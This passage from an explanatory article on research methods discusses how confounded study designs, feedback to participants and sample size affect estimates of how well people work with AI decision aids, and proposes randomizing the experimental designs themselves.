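| Participants learned the right answers | 24 | +0.30 (95% interval −0.18 to 0.48) |
| Participants did not | 148 | −0.31 (95% interval −0.48 to −0.11) |

People can plausibly use an explanation better once they have seen when the AI goes wrong. But none of the studies randomized which participants learned the right answers, so the difference may come from something else that the studies with feedback had in common.

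Suppose feedback has no effect, but researchers who provide it tend to choose tasks that people do well. Say people are better than the AI in 80% of the studies with feedback and 30% of those without. If we apply the 2024 averages (0.46 where people are better and −0.54 where the AI is better), the studies with feedback would show an advantage of 0.26 (0.8 × 0.46 − 0.2 × 0.54), and the others a shortfall of 0.24 (0.3 × 0.46 − 0.7 × 0.54). The gap of 0.50 would look like a large benefit of feedback, but the choice of tasks would explain all of it.

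Berger and colleagues tried to rule out such explanations by adding the features from the 2024 review to their analysis one at a time, and the direction of the result never changed. Any one of those features is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but several acting together, or features that nobody recorded, still could. Berger and colleagues call their results correlational and ask for experiments that vary feedback directly.

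Some design choices tend to occur together for practical reasons. A researcher who recruits online can easily get hundreds of people, pay each a few dollars and assign each to one condition. A researcher who studies radiologists may have only 20 and will want each to work both with and without the aid. If case-level trials found smaller effects than the rest, the cause could be the mixing of cases, the participants' expertise or the stakes. Vaccaro and colleagues give the same warning about their 2026 review, which tested each feature separately even though the features overlap.

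Berger and colleagues also conclude that the literature underestimates what people and AI could achieve together. They may be right, but the existing estimates could still be accurate for some uses. Bail judges, for example, get little feedback, so an experiment without feedback resembles their work more closely than one with it.

### Randomizing the design itself

Several of the experiments described earlier randomized a single design choice, such as when the advice appeared or how much people earned. Randomizing many designs at once would also show how much the answer to a research question depends on who designed the experiment.

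*Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) used many experimental designs to test a single question outside AI, whether competition makes people behave less morally. Research teams submitted 95 designs. The organizers randomly selected 45 and randomly assigned 18,123 participants among them. On average, competition had a small harmful effect on moral behavior. Results varied across the designs substantially more than chance would produce, and differences between participants could not explain this variation because participants were randomly assigned.

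Nobody knows whether experiments on decision aids vary as much. If they do, the confidence interval from any single trial understates how much the result could differ under another reasonable design, because it accounts only for chance in who took part and which cases they saw.

Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature* that combining the results of separately designed experiments is inefficient at best and may not happen at all. They propose defining the range of possible designs in advance and sampling from it. To study a decision aid, researchers could keep the cases and the model the same and independently randomize everything else: whether a participant sees the aid on half the cases or all of them, gives an initial answer, learns the right answers or earns a bonus. They could then separate the effect of each choice on the measured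 benefit of the aid from the effects of the others.

Comparing an aid's effect between two designs is difficult because it takes many participants. Suppose 89 decision makers, the median in Wang and Baiocchi's review, are just enough to detect the effect. To compare it between designs, researchers must estimate it twice, each time with half the people, and subtract. Reaching the same precision takes four times as many people, or 356. Detecting a change half the size of the effect takes 16 times as many, or about 1,400.

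Researchers can recruit 1,400 people online but would struggle to recruit 1,400 radiologists, so they would probably have to compare the designs on lay people first. They might then miss a design choice that affects only experts, as the order of errors did in the insect experiment.
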